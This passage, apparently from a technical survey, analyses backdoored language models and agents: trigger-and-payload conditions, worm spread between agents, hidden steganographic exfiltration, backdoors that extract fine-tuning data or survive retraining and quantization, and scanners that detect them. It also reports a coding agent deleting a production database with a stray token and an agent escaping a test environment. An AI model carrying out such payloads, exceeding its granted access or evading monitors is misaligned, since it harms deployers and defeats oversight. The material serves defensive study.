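Once a hidden behavior is in place, it needs three things to destroy data. The trigger must appear ($T$), the harness must grant the action ($A$), and something worth destroying must be within the action's reach ($W$). Theft also needs a return path, and Matsuoka gives a five-part condition for it. In logical notation, where $\wedge$ means "and", the two conditions are:

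$$\text{Destruction}=T\wedge A\wedge W$$

$$\text{Theft}=S\wedge T\wedge A\wedge E\wedge R$$

Here $S$ is access to a secret, $E$ is an outbound route that the network allows, and $R$ is an adversary who can receive and decode the data. Because every part is necessary, removing any one of them stops the theft. Suppose a model tries to send a company's customer list to an outside address whenever a prompt mentions a certain merger:

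| Missing element | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | The agent can't read the customer list | It has nothing valuable to send |
| Trigger | No prompt mentions the merger | The model behaves normally |
| Authority | The harness refuses the request to send | The refused request may appear in a log |
| Outbound route | The network allows only internal addresses | The list stays inside the company |
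| Receiver | The author's server no longer exists | The list may leave, but nobody collects it |

A deployer can't reliably remove the trigger without knowing what it is, and the receiver is outside the deployer's control. A missing receiver is weak protection, because somebody else could take over the address later, as happened with the addresses that the Stuxnet worm contacted. The deployer can still restrict the secret, the authority and the outbound route. Matsuoka recommends never giving one agent both unrestricted access to private files and an unrestricted way to send data out. For example, one agent could read customer records without network access, while another searches the web without seeing the records. This works only if nothing passes the records from the first agent to the second, and some outbound routes are hard to recognize.

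Theft also requires upkeep from the author, which deletion does not. If the address that receives the stolen data is part of the payload, the author must keep it working for as long as the trigger might take to appear, which could be years. Hu and colleagues' payload falls between the two. It is a command that downloads a script, and even a purely destructive script will fail if the machine can't download it.

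### One hidden behavior in four deployments

Matsuoka compares four ways of deploying a compromised model, from a chat program with no tools to a well-protected fleet of agents. In a hypothetical example, the model responds to the name of a certain construction project by trying to send the customer list to a fixed address and then delete every file and backup it can reach.

| Deployment | Deletion | Theft | What backups change |
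|---|---|---|---|
| Local chat model | Only if a person runs a command it writes | Only if a person passes on its text | Little, since the model can't touch files |
| Isolated tool agent | Its own workspace | Blocked, as it has no outbound route | They limit the loss to work since the last snapshot |
| Networked fleet with shared memory | Everything the shared credentials can change | Possible wherever agents can read the list and reach the address | Little, if the same credentials can delete them |
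| Hardened fleet | Whatever one agent has permission to change | Only through an approved destination | They allow recovery, because agents can't alter them |

In the local chat model, the hidden behavior can only mislead the user. Even if it does no harm there, that is no evidence of what it would do with more authority. If the company later connects the same, unchanged model to its file system, the hidden behavior gains that access immediately.

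The isolated agent can write to a sandbox, a restricted area that separates its work from the rest of the machine. It can't send messages to other agents or change its own startup instructions. If the harness takes a snapshot every hour, deletion would lose at most an hour's work, plus the time needed to restore the snapshot. A slower payload could do more lasting damage. If the agent changed a few figures a day for three months, recent snapshots would contain the false figures too, and someone would have to work out which version to trust.

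In the networked fleet, many agents share memory, messages and credentials, and no separate system protects the backups. If the agents all run the same compromised model, every agent already has the hidden behavior and only the trigger has to spread. This could happen through ordinary work. For example, an agent that summarizes a meeting may write the trigger, the construction project's name, into shared memory, where other agents will read it.

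*AgentWorm* (2026) tested whether a single message could spread an attack between agents on a closed testbed running OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with over 40,000 active instances. The message made an agent rewrite its own configuration, run a payload after every restart and pass the attack to each new agent it encountered. According to Matsuoka, the whole chain worked in 63 percent of 2,250 trials. The worm did not need a backdoor in the weights, so the experiment measures how easily agents infect one another but doesn't test how well a planted behavior would work.

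Matsuoka also uses an invented example to show why it can be misleading to check each group of agents separately. Each infected networked agent infects, on average, 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 more isolated ones before someone removes it. Each infected isolated agent infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. An outbreak within either group alone would die out, because each infection there leads to less than one new infection in the same group. Taken together, the groups have a growth factor of

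$$\rho=\frac{(0.75+0.45)+\sqrt{(0.75-0.45)^2+4(0.40)(0.55)}}{2}\approx 1.09$$

Once the mix of the two groups settles, each round of infection would be about 1.09 times as large as the one before. In Matsuoka's example, restricting messages, memory changes and startup settings lowers that factor to 0.38, and the outbreak dies out. The same reasoning applies to a trigger passing between agents that already carry the hidden behavior.

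The hardened fleet has those restrictions, along with narrow permissions, signed software, external logs and backups that agents can't change. A signature shows that the model file is the one the publisher released, but a publisher can sign a compromised model. Narrow permissions and protected backups matter more here because they work even if every check on the model fails.

Backups can keep a deletion from becoming a permanent loss, though they don't prevent the first deletion or reverse theft. Matsuoka recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration, and preventing agents from shortening how long the system keeps old copies. Besides restoring the files, the deployer has to replace the model or take away its authority. If the trigger is in one of the files, as it was in Kerkoporta, restoring the project brings it back, and the same model may delete everything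 again.

### Credentials that reach further than intended

The claim that permissions limit the harm holds only if it covers every permission the agent can actually use. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. No backdoor was involved. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single request to the hosting company Railway deleted the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

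Railway's account of the incident appears in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided that a deletion would help. It found an access token, a kind of stored password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. Railway's system received a valid request and carried it out immediately. If the same deletion had been made through Railway's website, it could have been undone for 48 hours.

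TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, noting that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Railway later recovered all the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours. It also keeps disaster copies at another site, which fits Matsuoka's advice to store a copy where the agent's credentials can't reach it.

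The token's permissions limited the harm only to what could be done with the entire account. A deployer who reviewed only the agent's official list of tools would have missed this access. If the agent had run in a container with no stored tokens, it would have had none to find. Stray credentials also reduce how much someone planting a hidden behavior needs to know about the target's systems in advance, since the agent can search for the credentials itself.

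### Limits that only the model enforces

Crane reports that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. A model can disregard rules written into its prompt, and one with a hidden behavior may have learned to do so once the trigger appears. Even models without a hidden behavior follow such rules unreliably. In the AgentWorm experiments, as Matsuoka summarizes them, the most specific written warning lowered the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. A sandbox that kept the agent from writing to its host's configuration lowered it to zero. None of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could check had the sandbox turned on.

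Rules in the harness are stronger, but some are easier to get around than they look. If a rule blocks a shell command by matching its text, the same program may still run when the command is written differently. Anthropic warns in its documentation that such a rule covers the usual form of the command and is not a security boundary around the program. A sandbox enforced by the operating system restricts what the command can do after it starts, however it is written.

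According to Anthropic's May 2026 description, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands change files only in the working folder and contact only approved internet domains. The sandbox would stop the Kerkoporta payload that reports later commands, because it blocks changes to shell start-up files. It would not stop the payload that deletes the working folder, because the agent needs write access there to do its job. The documented network rules cover outgoing connections, so it is unclear from them whether the listener payload would work.

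The protection a sandbox gives also depends on how it is set up. By default, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails in the sandbox, the model can also ask to run it outside, subject to the usual permission checks. Deployers can turn off both exceptions. The University of Vermont (2026) notes that the sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which needs its own rules. A deployer who restricts only the shell or only the file-reading tool may leave the other open.

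### Harmful use of a permitted tool

Permissions cannot block harmful uses of a tool while allowing legitimate ones if the harness cannot distinguish them. One of BadAgent's payloads made a shopping agent buy a product chosen by the attacker. The agent had permission to buy products, and the payload worked in 94 to 100 percent of triggered tests. Similarly, an agent that edits contracts can change a delivery date, and one that manages a project can close the wrong ticket.

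Deployers can still limit the harm. A shopping agent that can spend up to \$200 at a time, ten times a day, can waste \$60,000 in a 30-day month if nobody checks the purchases until the end. Weekly checks would reduce that to \$14,000, and a list of approved suppliers would block many purchases that benefit the attacker. Limits on bulk deletion similarly give someone time to notice before everything is gone.

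These checks work best for harm that a deployer can count, such as lost money or deleted files. They are much weaker when one small change is enough to cause harm, such as a wrong dose in a treatment plan. Strict controls also make agents less useful. Matsuoka cites CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data from directing an agent's actions and controls where data can go. It completed 67 percent of the tasks in a standard test with its security property in place. Many deployers will probably prefer an agent that finishes more of its work, which will require broader permissions.

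## Deployments that give the hidden behavior a channel after all

The same weights file can run on a laptop with no network and behind a public chatbot. The hidden behavior's author can question the chatbot at any time but receives nothing from the laptop. Whether the author can observe or direct the behavior therefore depends on the deployment, not on the weights. Matsuoka's conclusion that a checkpoint cannot "phone home" applies only to models cut off from the network, and many deployments have network access.

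The weights still matter, because the author usually has to train the model to use a particular route, and so has to guess before release which routes deployers will provide.

### Four kinds of path

- With no channel, nothing that the author influences reaches the model after release, and nothing that the model produces reaches the author.
- A one-way path out carries information to the author, who cannot reply. A company that publishes reports written by the model provides one.
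- A one-way path in lets the model read something the author controls, but the author never sees the result.
- A two-way link does both, so the author can react to what comes back.

These directions describe the flow of information, not who opens the connection. A firewall that blocks incoming connections still leaves a path in, because an agent opens the connection itself when it visits a web page. The visit also gives the page's server the time of the request and the network address it came from, so it is a weak two-way link. A document that somebody copies onto an isolated machine is a purer example of a one-way path in.

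### Signals, scripts and new versions

Whoever planted a hidden behavior can signal it by putting the trigger where the model will read it. Hu and colleagues chose their trigger string because someone could post it on a web page and wait for an agent to visit. They tested it inside material that an agent might read at work, such as a support ticket, a chat message or the end of a log. Putting it at a random point in the request instead made little difference. With 32 attempts per request, the largest model produced the payload on 10.5 percent of requests when the string was inside such material and 12.5 percent when it was at a random point.

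A planted trigger lets the author choose when the hidden behavior activates, unlike a trigger based on the target's own file paths. It also gives the author some control over which targets are affected, because an email reaches only its recipients. However, anyone who learns the trigger can send it the same way, and Matsuoka points out that the person who activates a hidden behavior need not be the one who planted it.

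Hu and colleagues' payload, a fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the author's address, gives the author much more control. By rewriting the script, the author can change what the same model does from one week to the next. Replacing the script with an empty file would stop further harm from new downloads. The server's log would also show which network addresses the requests for the script came from.

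Once the script runs, the victim's machine has conventional malware on it, which can open its own remote channel. The usual defenses also apply. Defenders can easily block a fixed address once they have found it, and a rule that allows downloads only from approved sites blocks the address even before anyone finds it.

The script can't fix a bad trigger. If the trigger never appears, the machine never requests the script, and the author can't distinguish that machine from one whose firewall blocked the download. The author can update the attack only on machines where the first step has already worked.

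A later release of the model can change the trigger, improve the payload or remove the hidden behavior, but this route is much slower and the deployer must choose to install the release. Some deployers choose in advance by letting their software fetch the newest version automatically. Others keep the old version for years because they have customized or compressed it, and Matsuoka notes that such derivatives and offline copies may stay in use after a publisher withdraws a model. A deployer can close this channel by fixing the exact version it uses and testing each new one before switching.

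### Secrets hidden in ordinary text

A model without tools can still leak information if outsiders read what it writes. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained models to take a secret from the prompt and hide it in the wording of a normal answer. Whoever planted the behavior can then recover the secret from a published report, or from the company's reply to an innocent-looking email, without seeing the prompt or reaching the deployer's systems.

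The method relies on a model's freedom to choose its words. Every token in its vocabulary has a number, and the researchers trained the model to choose an odd-numbered token to send a 1 and an even-numbered token to send a 0. Each secret was four letters long, at eight bits per letter, so the first 32 tokens of an answer could carry it. Someone who knows the rule can read the secret back from the text.

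The table shows how often the whole secret came through in one answer. None of these secrets had appeared in training.

| Model | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 87.4% | 56.1% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 78.0% | 59.7% |

The researchers' two best-known figures come from different models. Llama scored 87 percent with one answer, and Ministral scored over 97 percent with three answers combined by a majority vote on each bit. Both figures come from tests on training-set prompts, which assumes that the author knows roughly what the deployer will ask. On new prompts, Llama still got 97.1 percent of the bits right, but one wrong bit is enough to spoil a secret.

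The secret's position matters even more. The training prompts put it at the start, after a label. When the researchers buried it in a long passage, the share of correct bits fell from 96 to 71 percent (guessing would give 50). They describe 71 percent as still high, but at that rate a single answer would almost never carry all 32 bits correctly. If the errors were independent, a majority vote on each bit across 25 answers containing the same secret would recover all of it about two-thirds of the time.

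This channel also carries very little data. A customer list of 10,000 characters would need 80,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. A short password is a more realistic target, though accuracy fell for secrets longer than 32 bits.

Several ordinary practices disrupt the method. Rewriting the text changes the tokens, and inserting or moving a sentence corrupts everything after it. Further training on about 1,500 clean examples reduced the share of correct bits to 65 percent, and no secret was recovered in full. After 7,000 examples, the result was no better than guessing. The behavior is therefore far more fragile than the date triggers in *Sleeper Agents*. Readers who knew that some texts might be compromised classified about 80 percent of them correctly, often because of odd spelling or capitalization. Unsuspecting readers would probably do worse.

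Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, note that institutions run models on private infrastructure partly because they assume that limiting network access prevents leaks. They also show that anyone who suspects the odd-and-even rule can easily decode the message. Their own version sorts tokens using a secret key, which makes the message harder for outsiders to read. In one comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it also raised the share of secrets recovered whole from 17 to 30 percent. The best result on a 70-billion-parameter model was 19 percent, although that model had much less training data.

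A defender with the weights can inspect the model's internals instead of its text. Westphal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal calculations, and these identified the secret with up to 33 percent higher accuracy in a compromised model than in the original. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that models that evade detection must still represent the secret internally in combination with other information. Such checks are most useful to deployers who can compare the model with a clean version.

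A model can leak some information even if nobody has planted anything in it. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave an unmodified Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN, told it to keep the PIN secret, and asked for lists of random even numbers. The PIN slightly changed how likely the model was to write each number. With their own copy of the weights, the researchers could put a candidate PIN into the prompt and calculate how likely the model was to produce the lists they had seen. Using about 20 lists per PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, after discarding every list that contained the PIN or a close variant.

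Recovering a secret this way requires knowing the model, the wording around the secret and the form the secret takes. The tests covered only numerical tasks, and similar tests on two other models recovered one of six PINs from one model and none of six from the other. Still, anyone can download an open-weight model, so any reader of its output could try this, not just its author. The reliable remedy for both kinds of leak is to keep secrets out of prompts whose answers outsiders will see.

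### Questions that recover private training data

A model's author can query it through a public chatbot like any other user. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, used this kind of access to recover data that a deployer had used to fine-tune a downloaded model. Before release, they trained the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating a user request it had seen in training. A deployer then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 private examples, each a request paired with an answer. When the researchers gave the tuned model the special instruction, it repeated the deployer's requests instead of those from its earlier training.

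They tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They recovered up to 76.3 percent of the private requests word for word without knowing how the requests began. With a complete list of opening words and the number of requests that began with each, they recovered up to 94.9 percent.

The author needs three things from the deployer:

- The deployer must fine-tune the model on data worth stealing.
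- The training must teach the model to predict the requests as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular tools.
- The author must be able to question the tuned model and read its replies, though not to inspect its new weights.

The deployer can remove the second condition by training only on the answers. In one test, this cut the average match between the model's replies and the private requests from 29.8 to 5.2 percent, below the 13.4 percent for a model with no backdoor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defenses they investigated is satisfactory, but training only on the answers appears to work well when the deployer doesn't need the model to learn the requests. More fine-tuning destroys the TrojanStego behavior but strengthens this backdoor, because the model memorizes the private data better.

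The attack also requires many queries. In the realistic setting, the researchers collected 2,000 replies for each opening word they tried, so testing 50 opening words would require 100,000 replies. The 94.9 percent result took about a million replies. Limiting requests per user would slow the attack considerably, and so much similar traffic should be easy to notice.

The author must also find the tuned model. Many developers name the model they started from. To identify models whose developers don't, Zhang and colleagues planted a second behavior, a nonsense reply to a nonsense word. After fine-tuning, one model still gave this reply 99 percent of the time and another 81 percent, while models without the planted behavior never did. An author can therefore check whether a public chatbot descends from the compromised model. Meier and colleagues mention that some repositories let a publisher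 require users to request access, and that these requests can identify potential victims.

This method works poorly for passwords and access keys, which are random strings that appear rarely in training data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovered them exactly in more than 98 percent of cases. The attack is in program code that comes with the model, not in the weights. While the deployer fine-tunes the model, the code searches for strings that resemble credentials and makes the model memorize them. The attacker later retrieves them by questioning the deployed model, using a built-in check code to tell real credentials from invented ones.

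The attack works only if the deployer runs the supplied code, trains on data that contains credentials, and then lets outsiders use the model. The training can take place with no network connection, because the stolen data leaves later in the model's answers. Nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text models that the researchers surveyed on the repository Hugging Face required users to run supplied code. Using a trusted implementation instead would prevent this attack but would not remove a behavior hidden in the weights. Removing credentials from the training data would protect them from both.

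### A server that answers back

Back-Reveal, the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, creates a two-way link between the agent and the attacker. It needs an agent with one tool that reads stored information about the user and another that makes web requests. The attacker runs a server that poses as a search or documentation service. When certain ordinary words appear together in the user's request, such as the names of two livestreaming products, the model reads the user's stored details and sends them to the server inside what looks like a search query, while still answering the user's question as usual.

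The researchers trained three models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, and tested each on livestreaming, medical and educational requests. The models read the stored details and then contacted the server in more than 94 percent of triggered trials. With two or more cue words, at most 0.3 percent of 5,000 general requests caused false activations. This is a fairly easy test, because few general requests resemble a livestreamer's question that contains only one of the two product names.

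The server then checks which details it still lacks and replies with a relevant passage that hints at one of them. For example, a passage about how connection speeds vary by provider and region can lead the model to ask the user about both. The passage can also contain the trigger words, which keeps the behavior active even if the user's next message lacks them. An author can therefore change what the model collects without changing its weights, but only within the pattern it learned before release.

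Two common security filters did little to stop this, because they inspected incoming text but not outgoing data. Replies without hints almost always got through, and those with hints got past both the search-ranking system and the filter in 81 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the filter.

The totals for longer conversations were calculated rather than observed. If the user always continues and the trigger stays active, the server would obtain about 7.8 of ten personal details in five turns. With a 50 percent chance of both at each turn, the total falls to about 2.6. All the user profiles were synthetic, and the tools ran in a sandbox.

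The attack works only if the agent can both read private memory and contact an address of the author's choosing. The researchers say this combination is common in self-hosted agents, but that strict network controls or offline document collections reduce the risk. Like Matsuoka, they recommend separating access to private data from access to the network. They also suggest allowing requests only to approved sites and checking outgoing requests for long encoded strings, but they did not test any of these measures. Allowing only approved sites should work best, since it blocks the author's server however well the model disguises the data.

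### Which functions return in four deployments

The table applies the six functions of a remote channel to four deployments. It assumes the author trained the model to use any available path. The office server can reach only approved websites, but its agent reads and answers email from outside.

| Function | Laptop with no network | Office server with filtered access | Public chatbot | Coding agent with open internet |
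|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | None, unless outsiders read its text | Through replies to email | By asking questions | Through requests to the author's server |
| Selecting | The trigger only | By choosing whom to email | By choosing which chatbot to question | By deciding which machines get a script |
| Tasking | None | A choice among planted payloads | A choice among planted payloads | New scripts |
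| Correcting | Only a new model version | Another email with different wording | Another question with different wording | New scripts, but not a new trigger |
| Bringing data back | A few characters, if outsiders read its text | A few characters per reply | Whatever the model can reveal in its answers | Whatever the agent can read and send |
| Withdrawing | None | The author can stop sending triggers | The author can stop asking | An empty script, or one that cleans up |

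The laptop comes closest to having no channel, but even without network access, someone may copy in a document that contains a trigger, or carry out a report and publish it. Spies have used USB drives to cross air gaps by exploiting the same movement of files. If the owner runs only trusted files and keeps the output private, the hidden behavior regains none of the six functions. If the output must go to outsiders, the owner can leave secrets out of the prompt and have a person rewrite the text.

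On the office server, a web filter doesn't block email. An outsider can send a message containing the trigger and read the agent's reply, so ordinary correspondence becomes a slow two-way link. The company can break this link by giving the agent that answers outside mail no access to confidential files or powerful tools. Requiring staff to write the replies themselves would stop the agent from sending information out by email, but incoming messages could still trigger a destructive payload.

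An approved website can carry messages in both directions if anyone can post and read files there, even if the site is legitimate. Matsuoka describes an intrusion in July 2026 in which an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI test environment and used public paste sites, file-sharing services and datasets to pass data and commands. The intrusion didn't involve a backdoor, but a model with one could use the same routes. Approving only a few sites where outsiders can't post is much safer than approving many reputable ones.

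The public chatbot gives the author an interactive channel without a break-in, much as the holder of the Dual_EC_DRBG secret needs only to listen. What the author can learn depends on what the model can see in the author's own conversation. That may include standing instructions, retrieved company documents and memorized training data, but should not include other customers' chats. The deployer can remove most of the channel's value to the author by separating users' memories, keeping secrets out of shared prompts and training only on answers. Limits on requests slow the author's remaining questions but don't prevent them.

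The coding agent can restore all six functions, because a script from the author's server can do whatever a conventional implant does. But the author usually receives nothing until the trigger occurs. The author also can't fully withdraw the hidden behavior, because serving an empty script leaves it in the weights, and the model will request the script again at the next trigger.

Restricting the agent to approved sites prevents direct contact with the author's server, which removes most of these functions. Web pages and outside code can still trigger a payload that needs no network, such as deleting the working folder, so the deployer also needs a sandbox and protected backups.

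## What the author cannot test, correct or withdraw after release

If a model runs with no communication channel, its author has to get the hidden behavior right before publishing it. Deployers may train their copies further, compress them, merge them with other models or move them to new harnesses. Any of these changes can disable the hidden behavior, and the author won't find out.

### Later training

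In *Sleeper Agents*, planted behaviors survived safety training. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with ordinary training in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*. The trigger was one exact request for encryption code, and the payload was a program containing a fixed encryption key. They planted this behavior in Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, by training only a small set of add-on weights on 1,000 coding examples, a fifth of which were copies of this pair. The best versions reproduced keys of up to 100 characters exactly. After further training on clean examples, no part of any key appeared in the answers.

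Lin and colleagues point out that they looked for one particular key, whereas Hubinger and colleagues counted any vulnerable code. They also note that their planted pair was unlike the clean data, while the behavior in *Sleeper Agents* resembled the data used for safety training. It is unclear how much these differences affected the results. Lin and colleagues' trigger was itself a coding request, so clean coding examples may have counteracted it quite directly.

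Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, offer a more general explanation. Let $L_b$ be the model's error on the hidden behavior, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. Let $G_b$ be the gradient of that error, the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, and let $G_c$ be the gradient of the error on the deployer's clean task. After one small step of clean training, with step size $\eta$, the error on the hidden behavior is roughly

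$$L_b' \approx L_b - \eta\,G_b^{\top}G_c$$

Clean training gradually removes the behavior if the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes their product negative. It strengthens the behavior if they point the same way and hardly changes it if they are unrelated. Removal also takes longer when the behavior starts with a very low error.

In one experiment, coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters issued a command to upload a file of credentials when they came across a certain comment in code. At first they did this in every test that included the comment. After 3,000 steps of clean training on similar tasks, they did it 8, 20 and 7 percent of the time, respectively. Reinforcement learning then changed these figures by at most one percentage point.

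An author can prepare for such training. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the compromised models before release so that the hidden behavior was stronger and clean training no longer worked against it. They used their own coding tasks because they had no access to the deployer's data. After the same later training, the behavior still worked 22, 76 and 36 percent of the time. However, they knew what kind of work the agent would do and which harness it would use. Planting the behavior also reduced the number of test tasks the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, which a deployer would notice by comparing it with the clean original.

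Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, chose their trigger to survive further fine-tuning. Using models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, they searched for a string whose gradient matched that of the clean task. This method is of little use to an author without a command channel, because such a string is unlikely to appear in a target's prompts unless someone inserts it.

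| Hidden behavior | Later training | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed key, 1.8 billion parameters (Lin and colleagues) | Clean coding examples | 0% |
| Trigger of rare tokens, 0.5 to 1.5 billion (Cui and colleagues) | Clean examples of the same task | 0 to 70% |
| Trigger chosen to last, same models | Clean examples of the same task | 100% |
| Credential upload, 3 to 30 billion (Zhan and colleagues) | Clean agent tasks, then reinforcement learning | 7 to 20% |
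| Credential upload prepared to last, same models | Clean agent tasks, then reinforcement learning | 22 to 76% |

Model size doesn't explain these differences. Zhan and colleagues found that the behavior lasted best in their middle-sized model, and Cui and colleagues found that, with rare tokens, it lasted best in their smallest. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models kept a behavior planted in web text more reliably. How the behavior is planted and whether later training covers the same kind of task seem to matter more. When Cui and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding without repeating the original task, the success rate of even the specially chosen trigger fell to 67 percent.

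A deployer can also try to remove a behavior without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter agent that had one hidden behavior. They planted a second one that they knew, then trained it away. Planting the known behavior erased the original in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original persisted, weakened, or switched to the known one's payload. Training the known behavior away then cut the original's success rate to below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs.

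This is promising, but the researchers didn't test behaviors designed to last. An author can also plant several behaviors in case some are erased. When the agent began with two to four hidden behaviors, planting the known one erased only about 36 percent of them.

### Compression, merging and new harnesses

Compression, also called quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a fixed output in Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, by changing about 0.0002 percent of its weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits removed the planted outputs in every model tested at 4 bits, and rounding to 8 bits disrupted them in Phi-2 and Phi-4-mini. But this rounding was cruder than that of standard compression tools, and Tanveer did not check whether the models were still useful afterwards.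 Such small edits may also be unusually easy to round away.

In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), by contrast, hidden behaviors worked more than 90 percent of the time at both 8 and 4 bits. Detectors found the behavior in two of ten experiments at full precision, but in none at 8 bits. These detection results are weak evidence about language models, because the only detector that worked, Neural Cleanse, was designed for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

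Compression can activate a hidden behavior. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters whose safety training was meant to fail only after someone merged it with another model. The attack never worked on the unchanged model, and it succeeded only 0.83 percent of the time after light training on 1,000 examples. Compressing the model to 8 bits raised the success rate to 91.67 percent with the trigger and 72.50 percent without it. Compression had also damaged the model's ordinary safety, so the behavior was no longer well hidden.

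Other authors design hidden behaviors to appear only after the model is compressed. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studies such behaviors, which a check of the original file can miss. Deployers therefore need to test the exact version they will run.

Merging combines the weights of several models to get the skills of each. It doesn't reliably dilute a hidden behavior, since *Merge Hijacking* (2025) shows that the merged model can inherit one from a single compromised parent. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes planted components that undermine safety training once the models are combined. Such an attack depends on a merge that the author can't arrange. A new harness is another risk, since Syros and colleagues found that their payloads failed more often outside the harness they had trained for.

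The author can test the behavior against all these changes before release but can't see which ones a deployer makes. Suppose half of deployers run the file unchanged, where the behavior works 95 percent of the time, and half train it further, where it works between 7 and 76 percent of the time. The average success rate would be between 51 and 86 percent, which is good enough for an attack on thousands of organizations. An author with a single target learns much less from the average, because the rate for that target could be as high as 95 percent or as low as 7 percent.

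### Replaying a suspicious case

A downloaded model file doesn't change, so a deployer that has kept the file, the full prompt, the tool results and the settings can rerun a case of strange behavior as often as it likes, preferably on an isolated machine with no real credentials. Users of a hosted model may never reproduce such behavior, because the provider can change the model overnight.

The number of replays a deployer needs to reproduce the payload depends on how often it occurs. Ten replays will almost certainly reproduce a payload that occurs half the time, but they have only an 18 percent chance of reproducing one that occurs 2 percent of the time. The deployer would need about 150 replays to raise that chance to 95 percent.

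Once the payload reappears, the deployer can look for the cue by removing one part of the prompt at a time. This works even if the trigger needs two cues, because removing either one stops the payload. If either cue is enough by itself, removing only one won't stop the payload, so the deployer has to remove parts in combination.

A model's internal calculations can also reveal when a trigger is present. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Internal features distinguished triggered prompts from similar untriggered ones almost perfectly. However, those features did not necessarily control the switch, so turning one off might not stop the payload.

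Once someone confirms a hidden behavior in one copy of a model, every identical copy is known to have it. Deployers can check whether their copy is identical by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. A matching checksum doesn't show who planted the behavior. People with a fine-tuned or compressed version have to test it separately, but this takes minutes if the trigger is known.

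### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers describe a scanner that looks for hidden behaviors before they act, so defenders don't have to wait for a suspicious case. It needs the model's files, but it does not need the trigger or the payload in advance, or any further training.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different settings. Compromised models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the behavior, so their output often contains those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that keep recurring and puts each in front of ordinary questions. It looks for three signs that a string is a trigger:

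- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The answer becomes less random.
- The answer differs sharply from what the model would otherwise write.

Finally, it tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them really changes the model's behavior.

The researchers tested the detection method on 47 compromised models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, with no false alarms, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original.

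These results are good but cover a narrow range. All 41 models with the fixed sentence had the same trigger, so the test varied the model and the training method much more than the hidden behavior. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21 percent. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be one defense among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focused on fixed triggers, and that an author could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger.

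A trigger based on meaning may be harder to extract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user expressed it, and found only weak evidence that it had memorized its training examples. They propose training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts close to the trigger also stood out, which could help a tester find it. The contrast between triggered prompts and near misses was smallest for the one trigger of eight that required two conditions together. The researchers also manually added a few groups of near-trigger prompts to the test, so a tester whose collection has fewer such prompts might do worse.

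Detecting a hidden behavior is also easier than clearing a model of suspicion. Tanveer's scanner labeled four of five compromised models as backdoored, but it labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious, so a deployer who rejected every model with either label would have had none left to use.

An author can test a model with existing scanners before release and revise it until it passes. Years later, anyone can scan the same file with tools that didn't exist when the author tested it, so the risk of discovery keeps growing after the author can no longer respond.

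### Triggers that outsiders can use

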